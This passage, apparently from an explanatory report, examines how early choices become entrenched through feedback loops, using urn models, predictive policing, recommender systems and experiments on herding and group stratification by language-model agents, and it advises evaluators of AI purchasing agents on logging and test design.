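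They analysed two remedies. One is a subsidy that covers the difference between a candidate's estimated skill and the highest skill that the data leave plausible, so that firms hire from groups they know little about. If the subsidy stops once there are enough data, its total cost hardly grows with the number of rounds. The other is the Rooney Rule, introduced by the National Football League for hiring coaches, which requires at least one minority finalist for each job. It ends the underestimation if interviews reveal enough about the candidates. But a permanent rule can keep a better majority candidate from becoming a finalist, and in the simulations the rule worked better when firms dropped it after 100 rounds.

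Temporary help works here because the firms' belief is false, and a few more hires would show it. In Coate and Loury's model the belief is true, so extra promotions may only confirm it. A firm should therefore find out which case it is in before it lowers the bar for newcomers. If trial orders go better than the agent predicted, the prior was too low. If they go as badly as predicted, newcomers may need time and a reason to improve before the firm can learn anything from another trial.

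Some evidence suggests that human managers fall into such traps. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) cites a labour market experiment by Lepage in which employers formed biased beliefs from their experience with earlier workers. Benson and Lepage's study of records from a large American retailer also suggests that managers developed biased beliefs about racial groups in this way.

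### When ratings steer attention

A shared rating system lets each buyer use what others learned, but ratings also come only from completed sales. In a preliminary paper, *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets*, Che, Kim and Zhong (2019) modelled a market in which sellers belong to two identical groups and switch between good and bad quality over time. After a sale, the system may correct a wrong rating. Buyers see each seller's group and current rating, and decide where to look.

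More sales keep a seller's rating more up to date. Let a be the rate at which sales correct wrong ratings, divided by the rate at which quality changes. The share of well-rated sellers who are good is 1 − 1/(2 + a), and the share of badly rated sellers who are good is 1/(2 + a). If a is 2, these shares are 75% and 25%. If a is 8, they are 90% and 10%.

Suppose buyers start giving more attention to well-rated sellers in one group. Sellers in that group who have become bad then lose their good ratings sooner, so a good rating there is better evidence of a good seller, and buyers have a reason to keep favouring the group. Equally good sellers in the other group get fewer sales, even though the rating system treats both groups alike. Extra attention to badly rated sellers has the opposite effect, because it moves the good ones out of that category sooner. The remaining ones are then less attractive,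 which gives buyers less reason to continue.

This trap arises only if extra buyers don't crowd each other out too much; otherwise they will go to the neglected group for quicker service. The number of buyers must also be moderate, as must the quality of the ratings. If ratings are very poor, a seller's sales history hardly improves them, and if they are very good, buyers learn little more from the seller's group. Improving poor ratings can therefore create unequal treatment, which further improvement can remove. Software libraries seem more exposed to the trap than packaging suppliers, since any number of agents can use the same library without waiting.

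When this model allows unequal treatment, at least one form of it is stable. Equal treatment may be unstable, in which case a small shift in attention is enough to end it. In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, identical groups can remain equal after a small disturbance if both start from a stable belief.

### Whether successes or failures get noticed

The outcomes that buyers notice can also determine whether a small early lead lasts. Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which a firm chooses between two workers who look almost equally good. In research, the firm mostly hears of successes. If the worker it tries first has no breakthrough, the firm's estimate of that worker falls, and the other soon gets a turn. In work such as flying planes, the firm mostly hears of failures, so each day without one raises its estimate of the first worker, and the other may never get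 a chance.

Supplying packaging is closer to the second case, since a late pallet attracts more notice than a punctual one. An agent that chose one of two nearly equal suppliers could therefore keep using that one until something went wrong. This does the firm little harm, because the other supplier was almost certainly no better, but that supplier may get none of the firm's business.

Past acceptances can also make the agent better at judging later options. In *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007), each acceptance gives the decision-maker information that helps it assess the next, unrelated option. A rejection erases that information, which makes the decision-maker more reluctant to reject. Sharper judgement also makes acceptance more likely when the bar is above what the decision-maker expects of a typical option. When the bar is well below that, sharper judgement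 exposes more bad options, so a run of acceptances can make the next one less likely. An evaluator should therefore measure d' again after the agent has gained experience, rather than assume that only its priors have changed.

### What to log

Most purchasing software records orders and deliveries, which are only the evidence that the agent's own decisions selected. To check whether the agent then uses that evidence to make later decisions, a firm also needs the following.

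| What to log | What an evaluator can check with it |
|---|---|
| Every bid received, including those the agent never opened, and its position in the list | Whether newcomers drop out before the agent applies any bar |
| The evidence the agent read and its probability of a good delivery, saved before the verdict | Whether accepted newcomers do better than predicted |
| The supplier record in the prompt, with outcomes and past verdicts marked separately | Whether old refusals count as bad deliveries |
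| The competing bids and the number of orders available | Whether a newcomer missed the bar or lost to a rival |
| What the agent wrote to memory after each refusal | Whether favourable evidence survives a refusal |
| Every delivery result, good or bad, and any results refused suppliers achieved with other buyers | Whether the firm notices only failures, and how good the refused suppliers were |
| Any random element in the choice, with the chance it gave each bid | How to correct for options the agent seldom tries |
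| Whether refused suppliers bid again, and what they changed | Whether refusal delays them, drives them away or affects their quality |

If storage or privacy rules limit what the firm can keep, it should prioritise keeping the refused bids. An evaluator needs the bid to rerun it later with the supplier's record hidden, and needs the supplier's name to ask another buyer how the supplier performed.

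## Predicting when early advantages grow

Even if the logs show that past orders help a supplier win the next one, its early lead may grow, persist or fade. This depends mainly on how steeply its chance of winning the next order rises with the number it has already won.

Sociologists call the growth of such leads *cumulative advantage*. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Robert Merton suggested that the Matthew effect also operates across science as a whole, helping to concentrate resources and talent.

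### The Pólya urn

The mathematician George Pólya devised the simplest model of this pattern in the 1920s, partly to describe the spread of infectious disease. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. If the colours stand for two suppliers and each draw is an order, both suppliers have an even chance of winning the first order, and whoever wins it has a two-thirds chance of winning the second.

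Pemantle (2007) explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that the share of red balls always settles at some value, which varies between runs and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After two orders, for example, the red supplier is equally likely to have won both, one or neither. Likewise, a supplier is as likely to win all of the first hundred orders as exactly fifty.

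There is therefore a 20% chance that one of two equally good suppliers ends up with more than 90% of the orders. An evaluator who finds such a split in a firm's records can't tell from it alone whether the leading supplier is better or was lucky in its first few weeks.

The first orders matter most. The chance that one supplier ends up with more than 60% of orders is 80% if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, but 37% if it starts with ten of each. An equally good newcomer facing a supplier that has already won forty orders can expect about 2% of orders in the long run, and has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling above half.

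With many options, the same process gives the leader a smaller share. According to *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024), the largest share among A equal options is about (ln A)/A. Among 1,000 equal software libraries, the one that leads by chance would get about 0.7% of uses, or seven times the average.

### How steeply choices follow the record

In Pólya's urn, an option with twice the record is twice as likely to be the next choice. Real agents may respond more or less strongly than that. Let n be an option's count, meaning its past orders plus the one ball it started with. A more general rule raises each count to a power γ:

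**chance of choosing option i = nᵢ^γ / (n₁^γ + n₂^γ + …)**

To see what γ does, take a supplier that has 90% of the record against one rival.

| γ | Leader's chance of the next order | Long-run result for two equal options |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | Shares even out |
| 1 | 90% | Shares settle at a random value |
| 2 | 98.8% | One option takes nearly everything |

When γ is 0.5, the leader wins a smaller share of new orders than it currently holds, so its share falls, whereas when γ is 2 it wins a larger share, so its share rises. In the extreme case, an agent always picks the option with the longest record, and a single early order can decide all later ones.

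The result for γ above 1 is stronger than it may sound. From some point on, one option wins every order. Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, gives a short proof, which works for any rule that gives a count of n some weight f(n):

1. Give each supplier its own clock. At a count of n, it waits a random time for its next order, 1/f(n) on average.
2. The sequence in which the clocks ring then matches the original process, because a supplier with three times the weight is three times as likely to ring first.
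3. Add up the average waits, 1/f(1) + 1/f(2) + 1/f(3) and so on. If f(n) is n^γ, this total is finite when γ is above 1 and infinite otherwise.
4. With a finite total, each clock would ring infinitely often in a finite time. One clock gets there first, and by then it has used up all the orders in the sequence. The other supplier is left with however many it had.

This can take a long time to show. The chance that the losing supplier wins more than n orders shrinks in proportion to n^(1−γ). When γ is 2, the chance halves each time n doubles, but when γ is 1.1, n must grow about a thousandfold to halve it. A short trial may therefore miss a feedback loop that would eventually exclude one supplier. A lead in a large record is very stable, however. Oliveira shows that a supplier with 52% of a large number of orders will almost certainly never drop to 51%.

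A lasting lead is weaker evidence of a growing advantage than it seems. *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* reports that when γ is between one half and 1, one option eventually takes a permanent lead, even though both shares approach a half. A supplier that has come first every year for ten years may have a lead of 51 to 49 that is still shrinking.

An evaluator can estimate γ by offering the agent options that differ only in their counts. If the agent picks the option with nine times the count in 75% of cases, the odds are 3 to 1, and γ is ln 3/ln 9, or 0.5. Repeating the test at several ratios and with larger counts can show whether γ changes as counts grow. Estimates near 1 do not settle the outcome. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, describe hierarchical states between even shares and monopoly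 when γ is close to 1.

Even slight reinforcement of the option not chosen can change the eventual result. In Friedman's urn, each draw adds balls of the colour drawn and a smaller number of the other colour. Pemantle notes that even when each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other, the shares eventually approach one half each. However, this can take extremely long. When each draw adds nine balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, it takes 32 times as many draws to halve the imbalance. With 1,000 and one, halving it would take more draws than there are atoms in the universe.

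### What a falling evidence bar adds

Nobody has to program an agent with a value of γ. One can arise from the way the evidence bar falls as the record grows. Take two suppliers that always deliver well. After n good orders, the rule for estimating a rate puts the chance of another good one at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is odds of n + 1 to 1. These odds equal the supplier's count in the urn. If m is that count, the evidence bar is:

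**d'/2 + (ln k − ln m)/d'**

When d' is 1.5, each doubling of the count lowers the bar by 0.46. But the chance of acceptance rises more and more slowly, because it can't go above 100%.

If the agent reads bids from both suppliers equally often and can order from either, the falling bar doesn't produce a lasting imbalance. The leader's acceptance rate levels off near 100% and the other supplier catches up. The lead lasts only if a supplier's record also makes the agent read its bids more often. Suppose the agent reads one bid a week, chooses a supplier with probability proportional to its count, and places an order only if the bid clears the bar.

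| Rule for acceptance | Good bids accepted with no record | Good bids accepted after nine orders | Chance that one supplier ends up with over 90% of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bar for both suppliers | Any rate | Same rate | 20% |
| Falling bar, k = 1 | 77% | 99% | 27% |
| Falling bar, k = 9 | 24% | 79% | 66% |

The two suppliers are equally good in every row. With a cautious agent (k = 9), the first few orders matter far more, because they make the agent more likely both to read a supplier's bid and to accept it once read. In the urn model, γ starts at about 1.9 and falls to about 1.2 after nine orders. It then approaches 1, so neither supplier disappears completely, but by then the split of early orders has largely determined the suppliers' shares.

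The result is different again when both suppliers bid for every order and the agent picks the one that looks more likely to deliver well. Whether an early advantage grows then depends on the strength of the evidence.

| d' | Leader's chance of the next order at a count of 2 to 1 | At 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 63% | 85% |
| 3.0 | 56% | 70% |

For comparison, the Pólya urn gives 67% and 90%. An ordinary lead fades when bids are informative, because the leader wins less than its share, and grows when bids carry little information. For two suppliers with similar records, γ is about 1.13/d', so leads grow when d' is below roughly 1.1. An evaluator who has measured d' can therefore make a first guess about entrenchment before running a long simulation. This guess assumes that the agent weighs the record correctly. If the agent counts each past order twice, γ doubles,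 and leads grow at any d' below about 2.3.

### When one option is better

Reinforcement often helps the better option. Suppose two suppliers each start with one ball, and the agent would choose the better one twice as often as the other if their records were equal.

| γ | Better supplier's long-run share |
|---|---|
| 0 (record ignored) | 67% |
| 0.5 | 80%, whatever the early luck |
| 1 | Rises towards 100% |
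| 2 | Nearly 100% in 80% of cases, nearly 0% in the other 20% |

When γ is 1, the weaker supplier's order count grows roughly as the square root of the stronger one's, so when the better supplier has about 80 orders, the other has about nine. When γ is above 1, the firm ends up committed to the worse supplier in one case in five, even though the other is twice as good. When γ is 0.5, the better supplier can't lose its lead through early bad luck, but it still gets more business than its quality alone would bring.

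*On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) models a market that ranks products by quality and shows shoppers how often others bought each one. The best product eventually takes the whole market, and expected purchases never fall along the way. If products are equally good, their market shares are random, as in the urn. The result favours reinforcement, but depends on ranking by true quality, which an agent can't do for a newcomer it has never tried.

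When buyers see both popularity and quality, popularity may also amplify the effect of quality. *Popularity and Performance* (2014) found support for this in data from eToro, a social investment platform. The more popular an option already was, the faster its popularity grew when it was perceived to perform well. If purchasing agents behave the same way, a newcomer that delivers perfectly will gain less than an established supplier that does the same.

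### Patrols that learn from their own finds

The best-known practical example of such a loop is predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models this as an urn. Each day, one patrol goes to one of two areas, and each area's chance of being chosen is proportional to its recorded crimes. The patrol finds crime at that area's true rate, and each crime it finds is added to the area's record.

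If the true crime rates are 10% and 11%, the second area eventually receives all the patrols, whereas dividing them in proportion to crime would send about 52% there. The shift is again very slow. If each area starts with one recorded crime and chance favours neither, the second area would need about 31 billion recorded crimes to reach 90% of the total. For any real police force, the imbalance in its old records will matter far more than a difference of one percentage point in crime.

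The mistake is to count finds without allowing for how often patrols visit. Suppose patrols spend 90% of days in the first area and 10% in the second. The first area then produces 0.09 finds a day and the second 0.011, so 89% of new finds come from the area with less crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* corrects for this by discounting finds from places that patrols visit often. Dividing each find by the chance of a visit gives the two areas scores of 0.10 and 0.11, and the patrols' allocation approaches the true crime ratio of 48 to 52.

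A purchasing agent can make the same mistake if it credits a supplier with forty good deliveries without asking how many orders the supplier received. The correction requires that each option have a known, nonzero chance of being chosen. It is also noisy for rare choices, because one find in a place with a 1% chance of a visit counts as a hundred. Crime reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they don't depend on patrols, but Ensign and colleagues found that these reports can't remove the loop without the correction. The model holds crime rates fixed, so it leaves out any deterrent effect of patrols.

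In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software, on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. They combined a synthetic population of the city with a national health survey to estimate where drug use occurred. Drug use appeared fairly even across Oakland, but two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as elsewhere. The algorithm would have directed patrols at black residents about twice as often as at white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

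Those results show that the algorithm reproduced an imbalance in the records. To test whether the imbalance would grow, Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would discover 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the next day's data. The gap in predicted crime between targeted areas and other areas then widened over the year. Because the 20% was assumed, the simulation shows that a feedback loop is possible but doesn't measure one in Oakland. Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), mentions another assumption, that people commit drug crimes where they live.

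PredPol objected that it leaves drug crimes out of its forecasts because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. The Markup (2021) describes contrary evidence from Los Angeles, where a study by PredPol's founders found that arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. That suggests the software did no worse than the analysts there, but it can't rule out a loop, because human analysts who work from the same arrest records could create one too.

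### Recommenders retrained on their own results

A recommender system learns largely from people's responses to what it has shown them. Researchers have studied this loop mostly with simulated users. In 2009, Fleder and Hosanagar modelled buyers who sometimes follow recommendations based on past sales. They found that these recommendations can introduce each buyer to new products and still concentrate total sales, because they send many buyers to the same products. In 2018, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated a recommender that was repeatedly retrained, and found that users' choices became more alike with no benefit to the users.

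Jiang and colleagues asked in 2019 when feedback loops in recommender systems become degenerate, meaning that a user's interests drift without limit. Their theory separates how exposure changes what a user likes from how the system narrows what it offers. Random recommendations and a growing catalogue slow the drift. In 2020, Mansoury and colleagues simulated repeated feedback offline and found that it amplified the bias towards popular items, generally more strongly for users from a minority group.

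A conventional recommender scores each product separately, while newer generative recommenders write out a short sequence of codes that identifies a product, and similar products can share codes. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems of each kind on Amazon data for office products and toys. In every cycle, the system showed each simulated user five products, a language model playing the user chose one, and the researchers retrained the system on the choices. After 15 cycles, exposure had become more concentrated in all four systems. The table gives the Gini coefficient for toys, which is 0 when every product gets equal exposure and close to 1 when a few products get nearly all of it.

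| System | Type | First cycle | Cycle 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Conventional | 0.598 | 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | Conventional | 0.569 | 0.760 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.933 | 0.970 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.903 | 0.916 |

The generative systems changed less, but they started close to the maximum, and both ended up more concentrated than Mamba4Rec. They did better on other measures. With office products, the lists shown to different users overlapped least under OneRec (a score of 0.064, where 1 means identical lists) and most under SASRec (0.223). The range of product categories in each user's list generally narrowed more slowly under the generative systems. For toys, OneRec's lists covered the finest categories more evenly in all 15 cycles than at the start.

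Yang and colleagues also found narrowing that a count of products might not show. The first code in TIGER's sequence selects a broad region of the catalogue. For office products, the ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of recommendations in the first cycle and 87% in the last. The system still varied the later codes, so users saw different products from fewer and fewer regions. An evaluator of a purchasing agent could similarly check whether its "new" suppliers all come from one region or one parent company.

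Larger models covered more of the catalogue. After 15 cycles on toys, the 3-billion-parameter version of OneRec used 233 of 256 possible codes at the finest level, compared with 70 for the half-billion-parameter version. The difference was smaller for office products, and the researchers tested no model larger than 3 billion parameters.

Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *EchoTrace*, studied three ways of using a language model in a recommender: to invent extra interactions as training data, to write profiles of users and products, or to make the recommendations itself. They simulated five periods with data on films, books and local businesses. The first two uses increased the bias towards popular items from the start. The third kept it level or slightly reduced it, perhaps because between 4% and 13% of its recommendations named things that did not exist, which made its lists look more varied.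 The overall bias towards popular items grew over the five periods.

By default, EchoTrace counts every recommended item as something the user consumed. This builds in a strong feedback loop, and Park and colleagues describe it as a stress test. They also ran a version where half of the new data came from people's real choices. The biases in that version were generally weaker but still present. On films, under the default, the system that made its own recommendations found up to 6% fewer of users' real choices by the fifth period. With the mixed data, it found 24% more.

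The same system appeared to rely heavily on its own past output. For 86% to 92% of users, the item in their history that received most of the model's attention was one the system had recommended earlier. When half the data was real, the figure fell to between 45% and 65%. Since the share of inserted items had also halved, the model may have been attending to recent items, whatever their source. The recommending model was an old 6.7-billion-parameter system from Meta's OPT family, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems.

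Both 2026 studies depend on how their simulated users behave. Yang and colleagues' users had to choose one of five products in every cycle and could not search for others or leave. Nobody checked these choices against real behaviour on the same data. Each setting also had only one run, which is a serious limitation when early luck can decide the result. In the urn model, the same supplier can win 5% of orders in one run and 95% in another under identical rules.

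## Testing AI agents in repeated choice

An evaluator needs several runs of repeated choices to tell whether the leading option won through quality or early luck. In a *parallel-worlds test*, the evaluator gives an agent the same options in many runs, or worlds, each starting with an empty record. The agent sees the growing record in only some worlds.

For a purchasing agent, the evaluator would:

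1. Write bids from a dozen invented suppliers and decide how often each one delivers well.
2. Run at least eight worlds in which the agent places 200 orders and sees, before each choice, how many orders every supplier has won.
3. Run further worlds with those counts hidden and everything else unchanged.
4. Compare each supplier's share of orders across all the worlds.

Suppose one supplier wins between 14% and 18% of orders in every world with hidden counts. If it wins about 40% in every world with visible counts, seeing the counts amplifies a preference the agent already had for that supplier's bids. If it wins 3% in one visible-count world and 60% in another, early luck decides its share. Longer runs can't replace extra worlds, because an early lead may affect every later order in the same run.

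A model that starts with an empty record still has what it learned in training. A supplier with a familiar name might therefore do well in every world, and the evaluator would wrongly credit its bids. To avoid this, the options should be new to the model.

### From Music Lab to language models

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts used this design in Music Lab, an online study published in 2006. People could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. The researchers ran two experiments, each with eight worlds that showed how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, and one independent world that didn't. The songs' success was more unequal and less predictable when people saw the counts. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads, than in the first, which arranged them at random in a grid.

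In their song experiment, Hashemi and colleagues adapted the design for 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs so that no model could know them from training, and used only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It saw all 48 titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and said whether it would recommend each one.

Every model had one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 worlds of 720 agents where agents saw the number of earlier recommendations. Eight of these 16 worlds listed the titles in random order (weak influence), and the other eight listed them in order of popularity (strong influence). Across all models, there were 168,480 agents.

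To measure how far the counts changed the outcome, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

**D = Σ p × log(p/q)**

Here p is a song's share of recommendations in a world with counts, and q is its share in the independent world. D is zero if the shares match and rises as recommendations concentrate on songs that few agents chose without seeing counts. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab under weak influence and about four times under strong influence.

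Reasoning models diverged much less than the others. The published ratios imply that under weak influence they diverged about five times as much as people did, but less than twice as much under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 nearly matched people, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, diverged more than eight times as much as people did.

The researchers also calculated what percentage of recommendations would have to move to a different song, on average, to make two worlds match. They averaged the difference in a song's share between two worlds over all pairs of worlds and all songs, then multiplied by 24, half the number of songs. For the eight models without reasoning, the result was 70% under strong influence, compared with 7% between random halves of the independent world. Most of what became popular in one world was therefore due to that world's history.

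### Early choices and self-correction

The first 30 agents in a world strongly influenced what followed. The table shows how closely two predictors correlated with a song's popularity, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

| | Independent appeal, weak influence | First 30 choosers, weak influence | Independent appeal, strong influence | First 30 choosers, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
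| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

Agents that run on the same model tend to like the same songs, so the first 30 agents' choices would partly predict the rest even without counts. A high correlation with the first 30 therefore doesn't prove herding by itself. Independent appeal predicted popularity less well, which is better evidence. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later ones almost perfectly (0.998), while independent appeal hardly predicted popularity (0.12).

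An early mistake matters less if later choosers correct it. To test whether they do, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half, and checked which half agreed better with the independent ranking of the songs. Among people, the later half agreed better in 15 of 16 worlds, and under weak influence the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77. Among the models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. Each world ended after 720 agents, so the models might still correct themselves over a longer run.

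More capable models were less prone to herding. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and its divergence was −0.85. All 13 models are older than today's best, so current agents may herd less on a task this simple. But even the less susceptible models did not reliably correct themselves.

### Being read and being judged kindly

A song's many recommendations may lead more agents to read its lyrics, and may also lead those who read them to judge them more kindly. Only the second effect involves a lower bar. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that both effects occurred, but they report no separate figures for them.

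The distinction matters because the two effects multiply. In the urn models, an early lead grows without limit only if the power γ, which describes how steeply choices follow the record, is above 1. Suppose an option's chance of being read rises with its count to the power 0.7, and its chance of approval once read rises with its count to the power 0.4. Neither effect is enough alone, but together they give γ = 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. As with the falling evidence bar, the effect on approval weakens as approval nears 100%.

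One of the study's checks tests the first effect indirectly. When agents could read 12 songs instead of four, divergence under strong influence fell in all 13 models, by 37% on average. Two worlds still differed in 48% of their recommendations, down from 57%. A short reading list therefore seems to strengthen herding, but it isn't the only cause. If agents had read all 48 songs, only the effect on judgement would have remained.

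For a purchasing agent, an evaluator can separate the record's effect on which bids the agent reads from its effect on how the agent judges them by showing the record only while the agent decides which bids to read, only while it judges them, at both stages or at neither. In the version that shows the record during judging, the evaluator should pick at random which bids the agent reads. Otherwise the agent may read popular suppliers' bids because of the count and other bids because something in them appealed to it, and the two groups won't be comparable.

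It was reasonable for the agents to give the counts some weight. The prompt asked whether they would recommend a song to others, and earlier recommendations are evidence of what others like. But the agents saw only how many had recommended a song, not how many had read it. Forty recommendations from 50 readers are much stronger evidence than 40 from 400. Later recommendations were also partly responses to earlier ones, which made them weaker evidence. The experiment doesn't establish how much a count should have lowered the bar, so it can't show how much of the agents' response was excessive.

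The independent world is also an imperfect measure of quality, because agents there still chose what to read by title. A song with good lyrics and a dull title would have looked unappealing. In a supplier test, the agent should read every bid in full in the worlds without a record, and the evaluator should know how good each supplier is.

The comparison with people is less exact than the comparison between models, because the people in Music Lab listened to different songs, downloaded them instead of recommending them, and could sample as many as they liked. They strongly preferred songs near the top of a list, while most of the models picked evenly from all positions. Some of the human herding under strong influence was therefore probably a response to position, so the comparison may understate how much more the models responded to the counts. Only a matched experiment with people could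 settle this. Each population also ran on a single model, and a mixture might behave differently.

### A hiring game with no differences to find

The agents in the song experiment learned what others had chosen, but not whether those choices turned out well. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what agents do when they see real outcomes. They revised the paper in July 2026 for ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

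A model plays a hiring consultant in an invented city whose residents come from four ancestral villages: Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, a job opens and one new applicant from each village applies. The model is told only which village each applicant comes from. It recommends one applicant, is told whether that person suited the job, and earns a point if they did. The 20 jobs fall into four kinds, from lawyers and bankers to janitors and cashiers. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job.

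The *stratification index* measures how far the model confines each village to one kind of job:

**SI = 2 − average of H over the villages, where H = −Σ p × log₂ p**

Here p is the share of a village's hires that went to each kind of job. SI is 0 if every village's hires are spread evenly over the four kinds, and 2 if each village gets only one kind. Random choices give about 0.25 rather than 0 because each village gets only about ten hires. People who played the game scored 0.84, and the leading models that Wu and colleagues tested averaged 1.39. A village would score 1.39 if, for example, 85% of its hires went to one kind of job and 15% to a second.

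The researchers tested whether the models associated the invented villages with certain jobs from the start. They offered each model single jobs without feedback, 400 times for each style of prompt, and obtained indices between 0.03 and 0.23. They compared these with the random score for a 40-round game, but with 400 hires divided equally among villages, chance alone should give only about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 (0.23) and Qwen 2.5 72B (0.19) may therefore have had a slight initial leaning when they answered without reasoning, though this would explain little of the stratification that developed during the game.

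Repeated runs also helped to distinguish preferences learned during a run from those the models already had. When the game used real ethnic groups and jobs stereotypically linked to them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash stratified heavily, with indices from 1.21 to 1.52. But groups ended up in the same jobs across runs much more consistently than in the original game. That suggests the models were mostly following stereotypes from their training, whereas the patterns in the original game depended on the early results of each run.

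Newer and larger models stratified more in the hiring game, although the more capable models herded less in the song experiment. These results are compatible because a capable model can judge songs by their lyrics instead of the count, whereas in the hiring game it has only past results to go on. A model that makes fuller use of those results will return more quickly to whichever village succeeded first. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that a more capable agent is less prone to entrenchment.

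### Does sticking with a good option cost anything?

One objection to the hiring game is that the models did nothing wrong. Every choice has the same 90% chance of success, so a model that always hires lawyers from one village earns as many points on average as one that rotates. Even a model that hasn't been told this has good reason to keep hiring from a village whose lawyers nearly always succeed.

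A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose one village is known to succeed 90% of the time, and every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely for another. The second village has an expected rate of 50%, so trying it once earns 0.4 fewer points on average. It has a one in ten chance of being better, and if it is, the average improvement is five percentage points. Knowing its true rate would therefore add an average of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 points to each later hire. Even if one trial revealed the rate exactly, it would raise the expected total only if more than 80 similar hires remained, and the whole game has 40 rounds.

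In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths reached a similar conclusion with an earlier version of the game. They simulated *Thompson sampling*, a standard method that draws a plausible success rate for each group from the results so far and picks the group with the highest draw. When all four groups succeeded 90% of the time, the method mostly chose one group and underestimated the others. The mathematically best strategy for a game of fixed length gave results consistent with this, as did two experiments with 2,404 people. When the simulated groups succeeded 10%, 30%, 50% and 90% of the time, Thompson sampling found the best one and estimated most of the rates accurately.

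The objection is therefore right about the employer's points, but the employer isn't the only one affected. Some villages in the game miss out on the better jobs through no fault of their own. The agent's false belief could also do harm later, for example if the agent tells another that Weki make poor lawyers. An evaluator should ask who a rigid pattern might harm before dismissing it as harmless.

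High success rates don't fully explain the pattern either. Wu and colleagues cut every success rate to 10%, which gave a sensible agent much more reason to try other villages. Stratification fell, but only GPT-4o without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scored below the random level. Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 without reasoning and 0.31 with it.

In another version of the game, the villages really did differ: each was best at one kind of job (a 90% success rate), worst at another (75%) and in between at the other two. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best village for a job only 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With 80 rounds, they did no better (26.2%).

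These figures make the models' exploration look worse than it was. With four villages and four kinds of job, 40 rounds give only two or three results for each combination. An agent that hired evenly and then named the village with the best record would be right about 33% of the time after 40 rounds and 39% after 80. The models did worse than that, but no amount of exploration within those rounds would have found the best villages reliably. To show whether an agent can find a better newcomer, a supplier test needs larger differences between suppliers or more orders.

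### What reduced stratification in the hiring game

In one of several variations on the game, Wu and colleagues gave each job a realistic success rate, from 6% to 87%, taken from GPT-4o's own estimates. GPT-4o's index was then 0.82 without reasoning and 0.60 with it.

More information about the individuals helped too. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age lowered the index by 0.43 on average, education by 0.59, and both by 0.70. Hair colour and tattoo shape together lowered it by only 0.42 (0.25 and 0.44 separately). All these details were random and the groups didn't differ, so even age and education couldn't help the models predict who would succeed. The details may have lowered the index by giving the models other possible explanations for a good or bad result. Gemini and Claude still scored around 0.7 in most of these versions.

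Four changes to the prompt addressed fairness directly. Three were general: asking the model to be fair, telling it that it valued equality and fairness, and describing the city as one that valued diversity. These sometimes helped, but much less than the fourth, which paid the model a bonus for variety. On top of the point for a successful hire, the model earned:

**1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from that village for that kind of job)**

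With this bonus, almost every model scored below both the random level and people who played with the same bonus. Gemini was the exception.

The result shows that most of the models could vary their choices when the objective rewarded it, but the bonus is very large. The first hire from a village earns a full extra point, more than the 0.9 points the model can expect from the hire itself. If the model has hired four people from one village for a kind of job and nobody from another, the bonus makes it worth switching even if the second village's success rate is up to 80 percentage points lower. As expected with such a large bonus, it reduced success when Wu and colleagues gave each village one kind of job that it was really suited to.

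The bonus also rewards variety even when the agent learns nothing from it. Even after 500 deliveries had shown exactly how good each supplier was, an agent would still earn more by rotating between them. A low stratification index under this bonus is therefore evidence that the agent spread its choices evenly, but not that it explored sensibly.

### Rigidity with poor options

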